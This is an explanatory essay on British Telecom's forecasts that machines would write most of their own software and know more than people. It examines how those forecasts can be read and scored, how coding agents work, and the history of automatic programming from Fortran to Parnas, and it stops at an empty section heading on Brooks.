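# Forecasts that machines would know more than people and write most of their own software, and how they have fared

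## What the two forecasts say and what would make them true

People have repeatedly predicted over several decades that machines will write most software and will know more than humans do. The *2005 BT Technology Timeline* (Neild and Pearson, 2005), written by futurologists at the UK telephone company British Telecom (BT), gives dates for both predictions. It lists hundreds of possible developments, one line each, with the years when they might happen. It predicted that computers would write most of their own software by 2013–2017 and that machine knowledge would exceed human knowledge by 2016–2020.

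The list doesn't define either forecast. Neild and Pearson meant it as a starting point for workshops, invited readers to argue with every entry, and said they were "just saying they are possible". Elon University later copied both forecasts, still without definitions, onto a web page whose introduction presents its predictions as changes experts had thought highly likely. Readers therefore have to decide what each forecast means, and the wording allows quite different meanings.

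### Four readings of the software forecast

The 2005 timeline gives the same dates for two software entries, "Computers that write most of their own software" and "Most software written by machine", but they are different claims. A program could write most of the world's payroll systems without having written any of its own code.

The plainest reading of the software forecast is that machines will write most lines of new code. For example, a programmer at an online shoe shop wants the checkout page to accept discount codes. She describes the change to a large language model ("model" for short), a neural network that can answer questions and write code after being trained to predict text. The model writes 80 of the 100 lines she adds that afternoon. If models write most of the world's new code in this way, the forecast is true on the new-code reading.

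Even here, the machine-written share, the fraction of a body of code that a model produced, depends on which body of code is counted. Suppose that over a week the model drafts 900 lines for her and she writes 100. She keeps 200 of the model's lines and all of her own. The model wrote 90% of the drafted code but 67% of the merged code, meaning the code that the shop accepted into its shared codebase. If that codebase already held 50,000 lines that people had typed, the model wrote 0.4% of the whole. All three figures are correct, so a reader can interpret a machine-written share only if the report names the body of code.

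The all-code reading counts code of every kind, including what compilers generate. A compiler translates the text programmers write, in a language such as C, into the elementary instructions that a processor carries out. When a programmer types one line that adds sales tax to a price, the compiler turns it into several instructions that nobody types. Anyone who wants to exclude those instructions has to explain why a model's output counts and a compiler's doesn't, when both begin with a person's description of what the program should do. The best explanation is probably that a compiler needs an exact description and a model can work from a loose one, which is a difference of degree.

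The whole-project reading is that most software projects would run from start to finish without a human programmer. Suppose a café owner wants a web page where customers can book tables. He describes it in ordinary English, tries the result, complains that two parties can book the same table, and has a working page by evening. The shoe-shop programmer's project wouldn't qualify even if a model wrote 99% of her lines, because she is running it. The café's page still isn't a case of full automation of programming, in which machines do all the work of software development, because the owner decided what to build and checked it himself.

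On the own-software reading, which takes BT's wording literally, the forecast is about who writes the software that AI systems are made of. A chatbot depends on a good deal of ordinary code, such as the programs that feed text into its training, spread the work over thousands of chips and deliver answers to users. It would be writing its own software if, for example, it rewrote the delivery program at an engineer's request so that answers arrived faster. Pearson seems to have had something like this in mind, and a good deal more. *Re: New Scientist Note* (Finney, 2002), a post to a mailing list, quotes a page of Pearson's that had computers "designing their offspring" by 2015, with each generation designing the next one faster and better. That claim describes a feedback loop, but machines could write a large share of the code inside AI systems without one.

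### Three readings of the knowledge forecast

The forecast that machines would know more than people can mean more than any one person, and this reading has an easy form and a hard form. In the easy form, the machine only has to know more in total. Suppose a family asks for the safe dose of a kidney medicine, the past tense of a Portuguese verb and the reason a radiator valve drips. A pharmacist, a translator and a plumber could each answer one question. A machine that answers all three correctly knows more in total than any one person, though the plumber may still know more about valves. In the hard form, the machine has to know more than the best specialist in every field.

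"Human knowledge" can also mean what all people know together. This includes everything in libraries as well as things nobody has written down, such as which stair creaks in the village hall and how to start its boiler on a cold morning. A machine that had read every book in the world would lack this unwritten knowledge. Under this definition, the machine's knowledge has to be compared with both the written and the unwritten kinds.

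Both readings concern held knowledge, which is what a person or system can correctly state or use now, whoever discovered it. On the new-knowledge reading, the forecast is true if machines discover more than people do. A machine's result counts as new knowledge if it is correct and no person had it before the machine produced it. For example, a gardening club may want a tomato that survives a new blight, but it can't look up the right cross until somebody finds it. A system can have a lot of one kind of knowledge and little or none of the other. An encyclopedia on a disc holds many facts but discovers nothing, while a program that searches for large prime numbers finds new facts but holds almost no others.

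Pearson's own statements don't make clear which he meant. In *Technology Timeline*, Pearson (2000) expected that by 2020 "most new knowledge will be developed by synthetic intelligence", and that people would have to accept not understanding some of it. The quoted words match the new-knowledge reading almost exactly. The forecast on the page that Finney quoted two years later is that machine knowledge will greatly exceed human knowledge by 2020, which sounds more like a comparison of totals.

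Whether a machine can know anything depends on the definition of knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) sets out what five definitions from philosophy would require of a language model. It tests several of them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers together imply that a platypus is not a mammal. The model therefore did not know the fact under a strict definition, which requires holding no belief that contradicts it. It did meet a looser, practical definition, which requires only that the belief lead to mostly right predictions about relevant matters. It also met one that requires a justification, since it could explain step by step why the platypus counts as a mammal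 despite laying eggs. Many people would give the same four answers, so under the strict definition they would not know the fact either.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Of the philosophers, 54% said that language models do not know things and 11% said that they do. Computer scientists were more evenly divided, with 34% saying that models know things and 31% saying that they do not. In addition, 55% of the computer scientists thought such models could know things in theory, compared with 24% of the philosophers. Models have improved a lot since 2024, but better scores alone would not end this disagreement, because the two groups also preferred different definitions of knowledge. The definition of held knowledge above is based on what a system can state or use, so people and machines can be compared without first deciding what goes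 on inside either.

### How models learn and how coding agents work

A language model starts out as a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. Developers collect and clean a vast quantity of text, including program code. In pre-training, a training program gives the model a stretch of text, such as "she put the kettle on to make a cup of", and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment). The real text continues with "tea", so the program adjusts the weights slightly to make "tea" more probable, then moves on to the next stretch. After trillions of tokens, the weights reflect grammar, many facts and the habits of programmers, because all of these help predict text.

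Initial training produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet very good at following instructions. Developers then fine-tune it on curated feedback and specialised data (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). For programming, one common method is to have the model attempt problems and to reinforce the attempts whose code works. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computing power used while the model answers, rather than from larger models alone.

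The way models learn complicates both forecasts. Training sets a model's weights automatically, and the weights are most of what makes one model different from another. If the software forecast is about the models' own software, people have to decide whether weights count as software before they can judge it. If weights count, a machine process produced nearly all of that software; otherwise, the question covers only the ordinary code around them. Knowledge is hard to measure because the weights contain no list of facts to count. People usually find out what a model knows by asking it questions, and the result depends on which questions they pick.

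A model alone only produces text. A coding agent is a model run in a loop in which it reads files, edits code, runs it and reacts to the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's agent. The agent program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model either replies to the user or calls a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it calls a tool, the program runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model writes a closing message instead of calling another tool.

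*How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for a rival agent, gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. Tests are small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should. The agent runs them to see which fail, reads the error messages, searches for the files responsible, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. If any still fail, it repeats the process.

The loop stops when the model's output indicates that the job is finished, and the model can be wrong about that. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the everyday example of a "like" button, where the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands the result back for a person to check. Users can choose how closely to supervise the agent while it works. Claude Code can ask permission before every edit, but in recent versions most interactive sessions start in a mode where a second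 program reviews actions in the background and blocks risky ones. A model can take in only so much text at once, so on long jobs the agent replaces older parts of the session with a summary, and Anthropic warns that early instructions can get lost. These limits matter for the whole-project reading, in which no programmer is watching to notice mistakes.

### What a checkable forecast needs

In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Tetlock (2015) drew on years of running forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence community. Entrants had to attach an explicit probability to a well-defined outcome within a well-defined period. Forecasts can't be scored without that probability. When people are asked what "could" or "might" means, their answers range from about 10% to about 85%, and BT's "possible" is no more precise.

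A forecast that gives a probability can be scored. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event occurs and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 20% chance should happen about one time in five, but scores over many questions separate good forecasters from bad. BT's hundreds of entries would have suited this method well if each had included a probability.

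The outcome is harder to define than the date or the number. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide to writing forecasting questions, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Waymo runs driverless taxis, so "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and those may come months apart. Tetlock checks for this ambiguity with the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the future perfectly could answer yes or no without asking what it means. In a discussion with Tetlock, the roboticist Rodney Brooks said that people kept asking him in what year computers would reach human-level intelligence, and that he refused to answer because the question was ill-formed. Tetlock agreed that it fails the test.

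"Most software written by machine" also fails the test. A version of the new-code reading that passes might be "by 31 December 2017, programs other than compilers will have written more than half of the lines merged that year into the thousand most-used public software projects", with a probability of 15%. A fixed exam in fifty subjects could test the easy form of the one-person reading, by comparing the machine's total score with the best human total. An exam would not work for the all-people reading, because no examiner can write questions about things that nobody has recorded. The new-knowledge reading needs a rule for counting pieces of knowledge, which would settle whether the proof of a famous theorem counts as one piece and a table of ten million predicted protein shapes as ten million.

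Past AI predictions were largely informal, with fuzzy targets and no systematic tracking, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The review cites Armstrong and Sotala's analysis of 95 predicted dates for advanced AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier forecasts that had already failed.

Researchers may also revise a good benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or questions used to compare systems, while a forecast is running. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines the effect of such a revision on a widely cited benchmark that measures how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need. Across seven systems scored on both versions, a doubling on the old scale corresponded to roughly a 2.3-fold rise on the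 new one. With so few systems, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2.0 to 2.6, but a forecaster who joined the two series without adjusting for the change could easily mistake the effect of the revision for faster progress.

A forecast can also be right about an event but wrong about its date. Tetlock tells of an expert who in 1992 predicted a war between Russia and Ukraine by 1997, with Crimea and the eastern provinces at issue. The expert's score for those five years was terrible, but much of the prediction came true in 2014. Tetlock thought the later events should count for something but did not erase the miss. BT's forecast periods ended in 2017 and 2020, so each reading has to be checked against its deadline and against what has happened since.

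## British Telecom's technology timelines, 1991 to 2005

BT's researchers kept a calendar of future technology from 1991 and reissued it every few years under various titles. Paul McIlroy compiled the first edition. By the mid-1990s the work had passed to Peter Cochrane, BT's head of research, and Ian Pearson. Pearson was BT's futurologist from 1991 to 2007, according to *Ian Pearson*, a profile by the speaking agency Speakers Corner. Ian Neild later joined Pearson and edited the 2005 edition with him.

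BT used the timelines for its own planning. In *BT's Technology Timeline predicts what the next 50 years hold*, the company's announcement of the 2005 edition, Neild said that thinking about the future of education or lifestyles would affect how BT developed its broadband network. Other companies used the timeline to start workshops.

### How the entries got their dates

In 2005, Neild and Pearson listed their sources as the preceding edition, the web, magazines, chats with experts, and newsletters, including one by Cochrane. For the mid-1990s calendar, Pearson and Cochrane had surveyed scientific journals from around the world. Two of the 2005 sources, the preceding edition and Cochrane's newsletter, therefore drew on BT's own earlier guesses. Neild and Pearson did not explain in the document how they turned a magazine article or a chat into a date.

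Pearson and Cochrane gave some reasoning elsewhere, mostly about hardware. Pearson argued in 2000 that anyone who knows how fast many technologies are developing can anticipate what will be possible and when. In SCL's *A Glimpse of the Future (a web of unnatural laws)*, from August 1998, Cochrane expected his laptop to be 1,000 times more powerful in ten years and 1,000,000 times more powerful in twenty, which amounts to doubling every year (2¹⁰ = 1,024). He called the ten-year forecast certain because all the technology was already "on the bench".

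A trend like that can be used to predict when a faster chip will arrive. It might also be used to predict when machines will know more than people, if knowledge means stored text. *Do technophobes have a future?*, a mid-1990s article in The Independent in which Pearson defended the calendar as realistic rather than "wild guesses", gives forecasts of stored text, with ten Bibles on one chip by the end of the decade and all 32 volumes of the Encyclopaedia Britannica by 2005. *The ultimate PC* (Connor, 1995) reported a study of Cochrane's on connecting chips to the brain, which would let a person carry the whole encyclopaedia in their head. Extending the storage trend far enough gives a year in which a machine can hold everything people have written down.

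No such curve existed for writing software. The 2005 edition puts "Desktop computer as fast as human brain" in 2013–2017, the same years as both software entries, so BT's forecasters may have assumed that a machine with the brain's speed would soon have a programmer's skills. If so, they left out the hard part, which was how to get the skill into the machine. Cochrane suggested an answer in *British Researchers Plan Future Electronic Society*, an article from AFCEA, the US association for military communications and electronics. He thought artificial intelligence would "spontaneously erupt" once enough electronics were connected with enough randomness, but that idea provides no way to calculate a year.

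Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) later examined five famous AI predictions. They concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models of how something develops did better than expert judgement. BT's timelines relied almost entirely on judgement.

From 1995 BT also funded a group in which six senior academics from three British universities worked with its own researchers. The group's account, *The Future of Software*, was written shortly before 2000 and gives scenarios instead of dates. The group expected that most software, in a very general sense, would come from end users who might not realise they were developing it. It thought a program might generate software automatically from a good enough description of a business, though large systems would remain a problem. This is fairly close to what happens when a café owner gets a booking page by describing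 it. The group also set out an argument whose steps a reader can dispute, while the timeline entry "Most software written by machine" gives only a date.

### The editions side by side

The AFCEA article is undated, so its date has to be worked out from its contents before the editions can be compared. In its opening passage, 2020 is as far in the future as the rise of Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan was in the past, about 20 years. Thatcher took office in 1979 and Reagan in 1981. Cochrane gives the world's population as 6 billion, which it reached in October 1999. The article also refers to a BT list running to 2025 that researchers had compiled five years earlier, and The Independent wrote about a calendar to 2025 in the mid-1990s. The article therefore dates from about 1999 or 2000, and "the next five years" in it means up to about 2005.

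The dates below for the 2001 edition come from *Is the 'Technology Timeline Whitepaper' accurate?*, a 2002 discussion on the Straight Dope message board in which readers copied out and argued over dozens of entries. A dash means the AFCEA article does not mention the entry.

| Entry | Edition of about 1999 | 2001 edition | 2005 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers write most of their own software | Within five years (without "most") | 2005 | 2013–2017 |
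| Software trained rather than written | – | 2006 | Dropped |
| Expert systems surpass human learning and logic | By 2010 | 2011 | 2011–2015 ("average human") |
| Most software written by machine | – | 2011 | 2013–2017 |
| AI gains a PhD | – | 2016 | 2020s |
| Machine knowledge exceeds human knowledge | 2020 | 2017 | 2016–2020 |
| Artificial insects and small animals with artificial brains | 2020 | 2020 | 2016–2020 |
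| A transparent interface to a smart computer replaces learning | 2025 | 2025 | 2030s |

Neild and Pearson probably produced the ranges in the 2005 edition by sorting single years, like those of 2001, into standard intervals, rather than by estimating their uncertainty about each forecast. Every entry due before 2020 has a range of exactly five years, and the same few ranges recur throughout the document. The end of films on VHS tape and the moment when machines know more than humanity both have five-year ranges, though Neild and Pearson can't have been equally unsure about them.

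### Why one date moved and the other didn't

Between the 2001 and 2005 editions, published less than four years apart, the date for self-written software moved 8 to 12 years later, or two to three years for every year that passed. The date for "Most software written by machine" moved by 2 to 6 years. The date for machines knowing more than people changed from 2017 to a range that includes 2017.

The simplest explanation is that the editors revised a date only when it arrived. Six of the AI entries that the message-board readers copied out had dates from 2002 to 2005 and reappeared in the 2005 edition in nearly the same words. They included toys with intelligence supplied over a network, personal shopping agents and chatbots that 95% of people could not tell from a person. All six had to get later dates because the new edition's ranges began in 2006. Five entries with dates from 2017 to 2020,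 which had not yet been tested, also reappeared, and each new range included the old date.

That explains why the software date moved but not why it moved so far. The other five expired entries moved to ranges beginning in 2006 or 2008, while self-written software moved to 2013. Neild and Pearson may have decided that the two software entries described one event and merged their dates. They may also have become more pessimistic about AI in general, since they delayed two entries that weren't yet due, "AI students" from 2007 to 2013–2017 and the PhD from 2016 to the 2020s. But a general loss of confidence should have delayed the knowledge date too. In 2001 machines were to write most of their own software twelve years before they knew more than people. In the 2005 edition the gap was about three years, with no explanation of what would now happen so much faster. It seems that nobody had reconsidered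 the knowledge date, unless it rested on storage, which was growing on schedule and would have been a good reason to leave the date unchanged.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, found that the most common prediction puts AI 15 to 25 years away. BT's date for machines knowing more than people started in that range but got closer. It was about 20 years off in 1999, 16 in 2001 and 11 to 15 in 2005. BT pushed back its date for self-written software, which was about five years off in 1999, four in 2001 and 8 to 12 in 2005.

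The later date was still too early on the new-code reading, because machines were not writing most new code when the range ended in 2017. The coding assistants that made this a serious possibility arrived in the 2020s. On the all-code reading, the entry had already come true before BT printed it. One of the message-board readers pointed out that computers writing their own software "was the headline when FORTRAN was invented", which was in the 1950s.

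### What the related entries imply

The 2001 edition's entry "Software trained rather than written" came much closer to what happened, and is a fair description of a language model. It was forecast for 2006, one year after computers were to write most of their own software and five years before machines were to write most software of any kind. Training would have made sense as the step that led to both. The 2005 edition omits the entry, which had been the list's only hint of how machines might learn to program.

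Several other entries predict when AI would gain British educational qualifications. The first is a robot passing its GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Pearson told Wakefield (2002), for the BBC News article *Peering into the future*, that he expected this by 2010. He thought that by 2006 people could ask a robot general questions that nobody had prepared it for and get a response. In the exam, the robot would have to print its answers, because speaking them would probably break the rules. He expected A levels, the exams taken at 18, to follow a few years later and a degree a few years after that.

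The 2005 edition predicts that AI will pass a GCSE in 2008–2012, an A level in 2011–2015, a degree in 2013–2017 and a master's in 2016–2020. It predicts that AI will gain a PhD and a Nobel Prize in the 2020s, and that an AI will set up its own, higher prize in the 2030s. The midpoints of the first four ranges are two or three years apart, roughly the same gaps as for a human student, so the editors seem to have borrowed the timetable from schools and universities. Students need those years partly because people learn slowly and courses have fixed lengths, and neither reason applies to a machine.

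The order of these forecasts helps show whether the knowledge forecast concerns knowledge machines hold or new knowledge they produce. In the 2005 edition, machine knowledge exceeds human knowledge in the same years that a machine earns a master's degree and before one earns a PhD, which requires an original contribution. That order only makes sense for held knowledge. The 2001 edition has the PhD in 2016 and the knowledge date in 2017, which fits either kind. Pearson's expectation in 2000 that synthetic intelligence would produce most new knowledge by 2020 doesn't fit the 2005 order, unless machines were to do most of the world's research before earning PhDs.

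The software entries have the same years as the bachelor's degree entries, which implies that a machine with a new graduate's abilities would be good enough to write most software. The timelines place robots "physically and mentally superior to humans" in the 2030s, but an addendum of "wild cards", based on an idea by John Petersen of the Arlington Institute, gives 2015 as the earliest year for computers and robots to become superior to humans. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, since 2015 is only the earliest possible year, but a reader could use them to support almost any view of how fast AI would advance.

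### The claim of 80–90% accuracy

In its 2005 announcement, BT put the accuracy of its first timeline, from the early 1990s, at 80–90%. The announcement lists text messages, email spam and web search engines among the successes, but it doesn't mention any failures, a scoring rule, how many predictions were scored or who scored them.

A figure like that depends heavily on what counts as a correct prediction. *Back to the Future* (2025), by Cerillion, a company that sells software to telecoms operators, examines in detail nine of the 200 predictions that Cochrane and Pearson published in January 1995. If a prediction counts only when the thing described was in ordinary use by the stated year, one of the nine, or 11%, clearly passes. That prediction was for a computer faster than 10 trillion operations per second in 2004, and one appeared in 2001.

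If the scorer also accepts late arrivals, prototypes and similar technologies, eight of the nine predictions can pass. That is 89%, inside BT's range. Virtual reality in the living room, due in 1999, passes because some people have headsets today. Speech dialling, due in 2011, passes because phones recognise speech, even though Cochrane and Pearson expected the telephone exchange to do it. Three-dimensional video calls pass as demonstrations. The exception is personal numbering, a single number for reaching someone on any device, which Cerillion judged still not to have arrived. Nine predictions picked by one company aren't enough to establish BT's true rate, but their score can be 11% or 89% depending on what the scorer accepts.

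The choice of predictions also affects a list's overall accuracy. The 2005 edition includes many entries that continue an existing trend, such as a world population of 7 billion by 2008–2012, which came true in 2011. A list with 85 correct entries of that kind and 15 wrong ones about thinking machines would be 85% accurate, but a reader who applied that figure to the AI entries would be badly misled.

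Giving a forecast a new date can also keep it from being scored. Suppose ten predictions fall due, six come true, and the editors give the other four new dates in the next edition. The list is 60% accurate by its original dates, but 100% accurate if the scorer treats the four as still open. Self-written software got a new date this way in 2005. Cochrane's comment to AFCEA suggests that BT's researchers noticed their successes more readily than their failures. He took the forecasts that had come true, and others that looked likely to come true well ahead of time, as a sign that "the technology is speeding up", though by the same logic late forecasts should have been a sign that it was slowing down.

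Outsiders can do this scoring more credibly. According to the blog Cold Takes, a team called Arb spent about eight weeks collecting predictions by the science-fiction writers Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, and had contractors score hundreds of them. Anyone with the early BT editions could do the same, though the vague entries would be hard to score. Message-board readers often asked versions of "what does this mean?", and one reader wrote next to the knowledge forecast that he wasn't sure.

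### From possibilities to predictions

Neild and Pearson defended the list by saying they were only offering possibilities to start a discussion. A vague entry may even suit that purpose better than a precise one, since people can argue about what it means. The list also includes smart yoghurt with human intelligence and the creation of Star Trek's Borg, so nobody should have read it as an engineering plan.

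The defence is reasonable for the document but not for BT's publicity. A possibility that fails to happen was still a possibility, so a list of possibilities can't be 80–90% accurate. BT could claim that figure only by treating the entries as predictions. Pearson and Cochrane had done the same in the 1990s when they called the forecasts realistic and Cochrane's ten-year forecast certain.

Other people then left out the qualifications when they copied the dates. Green Motor's *What wheels may come* (2005), a short news item published the same month as the timeline, gives "rough dates" for the motoring entries and reduces each range to a single year. For example, it gives 2008 for cars with automatic steering, where the timeline gives 2008–2012.

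Elon University removed the entries' dates and grouped the entries under 2016–2025. It kept "Computers write most of their own software", although three of the five years in BT's range fell before 2016, and left out "Most software written by machine". It included the Nobel Prize entry, which BT had expected at some point in the 2020s. It listed two of the wild cards, fuel cells replacing the combustion engine and life expectancy approaching 100, among the ordinary predictions. The page also reports Pearson's view that robots would be fully conscious and have superhuman intelligence by 2020, at least ten years earlier than in the timeline he had just edited.

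On a related page, *Forward 150 / Back 150*, Elon University invites readers to judge how accurate the old predictions were. They would need the original dates to do that fairly. A reader checking in 2018 would have thought that computers had until 2025 to start writing most of their own software, but BT's deadline was 2017.

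## Automatic programming from Fortran to "No Silver Bullet", 1954 to 1986

The hope behind BT's software forecast goes back to the first programming languages. In November 1954 Backus, Herrick and Ziller, three programmers at IBM, completed a specification for Fortran, a language that would let scientists give a computer formulas instead of machine instructions. They wrote in the *Preliminary Report* (1954) that Fortran should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging".

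"Coding" then meant only writing out a method in machine instructions, while working out the method was called "analysis and programming". The group estimated that, of every dollar spent on an average problem, less than 25 cents went on analysis and programming, more than 25 cents on paying people to code and debug, about 25 cents on machine time for debugging, and about 25 cents on machine time for the final run. On these figures, eliminating coding and debugging would cut the cost by more than half, but programmers would still be needed for the analysis and programming.

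Other people had already made coding easier. *A Program for Translation of Mathematical Equations for Whirlwind I* (Laning and Zierler, 1954) described a program for an MIT computer that accepted equations in nearly ordinary notation and returned the solutions. In May 1954 the US Navy sponsored a symposium on "automatic programming". But according to IBM, users of such systems had to choose between easy coding with slow execution and laborious coding with fast execution. Fortran was supposed to combine easy coding with fast execution. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, by Backus, Beeber and colleagues, later described the aim as getting IBM's 704 computer to "code problems for itself" as well as human coders did, but without their errors.

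### From a formula to machine instructions

Suppose a shop adds sales tax to a price. Let p be the price, r the tax rate and t the total. The programmer types the formula t = p + p × r, in which the equals sign means "work out the right-hand side and put the result in t". The compiler splits the line into symbols and groups them by fixed rules. Multiplication comes before addition, so the formula means p + (p × r). The compiler sets aside a place in memory for each letter and then produces instructions roughly like these:

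1. Copy the number stored at p into a working register.
2. Multiply it by the number stored at r.
3. Add the number stored at p.
4. Store the result at t.

With a price of $20 and a rate of 0.1, the register holds 20, then 2, then 22, and the last instruction puts 22 in t. Before compilers, a coder wrote each of these steps by hand and kept track of where each number was stored.

The Fortran group estimated that a hand-coded program had at least 5 times as many characters as the same problem stated in Fortran, and sometimes 20 times as many. If compiled programs were about as long as hand-coded ones, the compiler wrote 83% to 95% of all the code, counting both the Fortran and the compiled program.

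Programmers still had to debug their programs. A compiler prevents clerical slips, such as fetching a number from the wrong place in memory, but if the programmer types t = p × r by mistake, it will produce a program that charges $2 for a $20 pair of shoes. IBM's claims became more modest. In a later Fortran primer, IBM promised to reduce programming time substantially and to relieve programmers of "clerical" work, but warned that users must still tell the 704 how to find the answer.

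### Herbert Simon and the extinction of programmers

In 1960 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon went further in "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" He thought it "far more likely that the programming occupation will become extinct" than that it would become all-powerful. He expected this because computers would increasingly program themselves, with people directing them through compilers.

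Simon was answering a fear that programmers would end up running the automated company, so he only ranked that outcome against the extinction of their occupation. He gave neither a probability nor a date for extinction. His sentence is consistent with a 10% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of programmers taking over.

The paper's most famous line does have a deadline. Simon wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "any work that a man can do". *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), an essay by a computer science teacher, dates the line to 1965, as many writers do. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early AI forecasts, dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980 instead of 1985. There is some basis for 1985 too. Langlois (2002) explains in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that Simon was writing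 for an anniversary volume of his business school and describing the future as of 1985.

Simon's argument about jobs relied on comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever is relatively best at it. Suppose a machine codes a hundred times as fast as a person and digs ditches twice as fast. If machines are scarce, it is more efficient to have them code and leave the ditches to people. Simon expected people to keep jobs that involve rough terrain, face-to-face service and some kinds of unstructured problem solving. Coding from a finished design has little in common with those jobs, so his forecast for programmers follows. But he also expected people to spend more time maintaining automated systems. When the system is a computer, much of that maintenance is programming, so his argument also gave a reason to expect more programmers.

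The number of programmers grew over the next few years. Ensmenger, in *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over*, reports that the United States had at least 100,000 programmers by 1967 and needed 50,000 more. The occupation was nowhere near extinct in 1980 or 1985. Simon's forecast looks better if "programmer" means someone who writes code to another person's design, as it does in US labour statistics. According to *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"*, about 700,000 people held such jobs in 2000 and 425,000 in 2019. Over the same period, the number of software developers, who also work out what to build, rose from about 700,000 to 1.71 million.

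O'Reilly's *The End of Programming as We Know It* describes a similar pattern with Windows. Windows spared programmers from writing low-level code to control each machine, and their number then grew. These precedents are weaker evidence about coding agents than they seem, because with Fortran and Windows someone still had to describe exactly what the program should do.

### Deriving programs from specifications

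In the 1970s and 1980s researchers tried to go beyond compilers by having machines derive programs from specifications, which state what a program should achieve but not how. A specification for sorting a guest list might require the output to contain exactly the names in the input, in alphabetical order. A machine could turn that directly into a program that tries every possible order until one fits. Ten names have about 3.6 million orders and twenty have about 2.4 billion billion, whereas a good sorting method needs fewer than 70 comparisons for twenty names.

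Researchers wrote transformation rules, each of which replaces part of a specification with something closer to an efficient program without changing its meaning. One rule might replace an instruction to sort a list with instructions to split it in half, sort each half and merge the results. Applying enough rules turns the specification into a program, which must be correct if every rule preserves the meaning. A person often had to choose which rule to apply next.

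Robert Balzer, who led one of these efforts at the University of Southern California, reviewed it in *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming* (1985). He concluded that, besides compiling a specification, a system needed a way to get it from the user and a way to check that it was what the user intended. Formal specifications were so hard to read that his group built a program to paraphrase them in English.

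Charles Rich and Richard Waters ran MIT's Programmer's Apprentice project, an assistant designed to handle routine details while a person made the larger decisions. In *Automatic Programming: Myths and Prospects* (1988), they described the popular idea of an automatic programmer that ordinary users could talk to, that worked in any field and that needed no help. They argued that a system could have any two of those properties but not all three. To understand a café owner, for example, a system has to know that parties sit at tables and that two parties can't share one. Researchers could write down such knowledge for one narrow field but had no way to do so for every field.

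In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1987) noted that program generators worked well for sorting and for some differential equations, where a system could assess a few parameters and choose from a library of known methods. He couldn't see how the technique would extend to ordinary software. He was also doubtful about expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human experts, because their builders had to find experts who knew why they did things and then extract the rules from them.

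Companies sold more limited versions. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* describes The Last One, a British product of 1981 that generated programs from menu choices and was meant to be the last program a human needed to write. Higher Order Software, an American company, advertised USE.IT, a tool that checked a developer's specification for logical errors and generated the source code once the developer had corrected them. Such a tool can find contradictions, but a consistent specification can still describe the wrong thing. If the café owner specifies that every booking lasts an hour and his customers stay for two, logical analysis will not find the mistake.

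Language models removed the bottleneck that Rich and Waters had identified, because pre-training gives them a working knowledge of cafés, payroll and shoe shops without anyone writing rules for each. An agent that builds a booking page from a few sentences comes close to having all three properties at once, but the owner still has to notice any double bookings it allows. Balzer's problem of finding out whether the specification is the intended one therefore remains, although the problem of compiling it has been solved.

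### Parnas: a euphemism for a better language

In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he explained why he thought nobody could build trustworthy software for it. One of his essays addressed the hope that automatic programming would help.

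Parnas described a 1940s paper in which Saul Gorn asked whether automatic programming was feasible and answered that it was. Programmers at the time punched holes in paper tape. With Gorn's system, they would write a short code such as CLA, and the computer would punch the right holes. Programmers now call that an assembler and consider it very low-level. "Automatic programming" later referred to Fortran. Parnas concluded that the phrase had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time.

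He argued that writing a specification that describes a method is already programming, and that a program generated from any other kind of specification is usually "woefully inefficient", as with the guest list. He added that people make mistakes in specifications just as they do in programs. For the missile shield, nobody had the information to write a trustworthy specification, so even a perfect program generator would not have helped.

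Coding agents fit Parnas's definition only in part. A person who asks an agent for a booking page is still telling a computer what to do at a higher level than before. But a programming language has fixed rules that determine what the compiled program must do, while a request like "Let customers book a table" leaves much of the program's behavior open. The agent now makes decisions that a Fortran programmer had to make, such as how long a booking lasts, what happens when someone cancels and whether a party of five can take a table for four. Two runs with the same request may therefore produce pages that behave differently.

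Parnas's inefficiency argument is also much weaker now. A model trained on many sorting programs can write a fast one from a request that doesn't specify a method. Parnas had limited his prediction to systems with little computing capacity and strict deadlines, where it is harder to refute. His point about missing information still fully applies. If nobody knows what an incoming decoy looks like, an agent can only guess at the code needed to recognise it.

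### Brooks: essential and accidental difficulty

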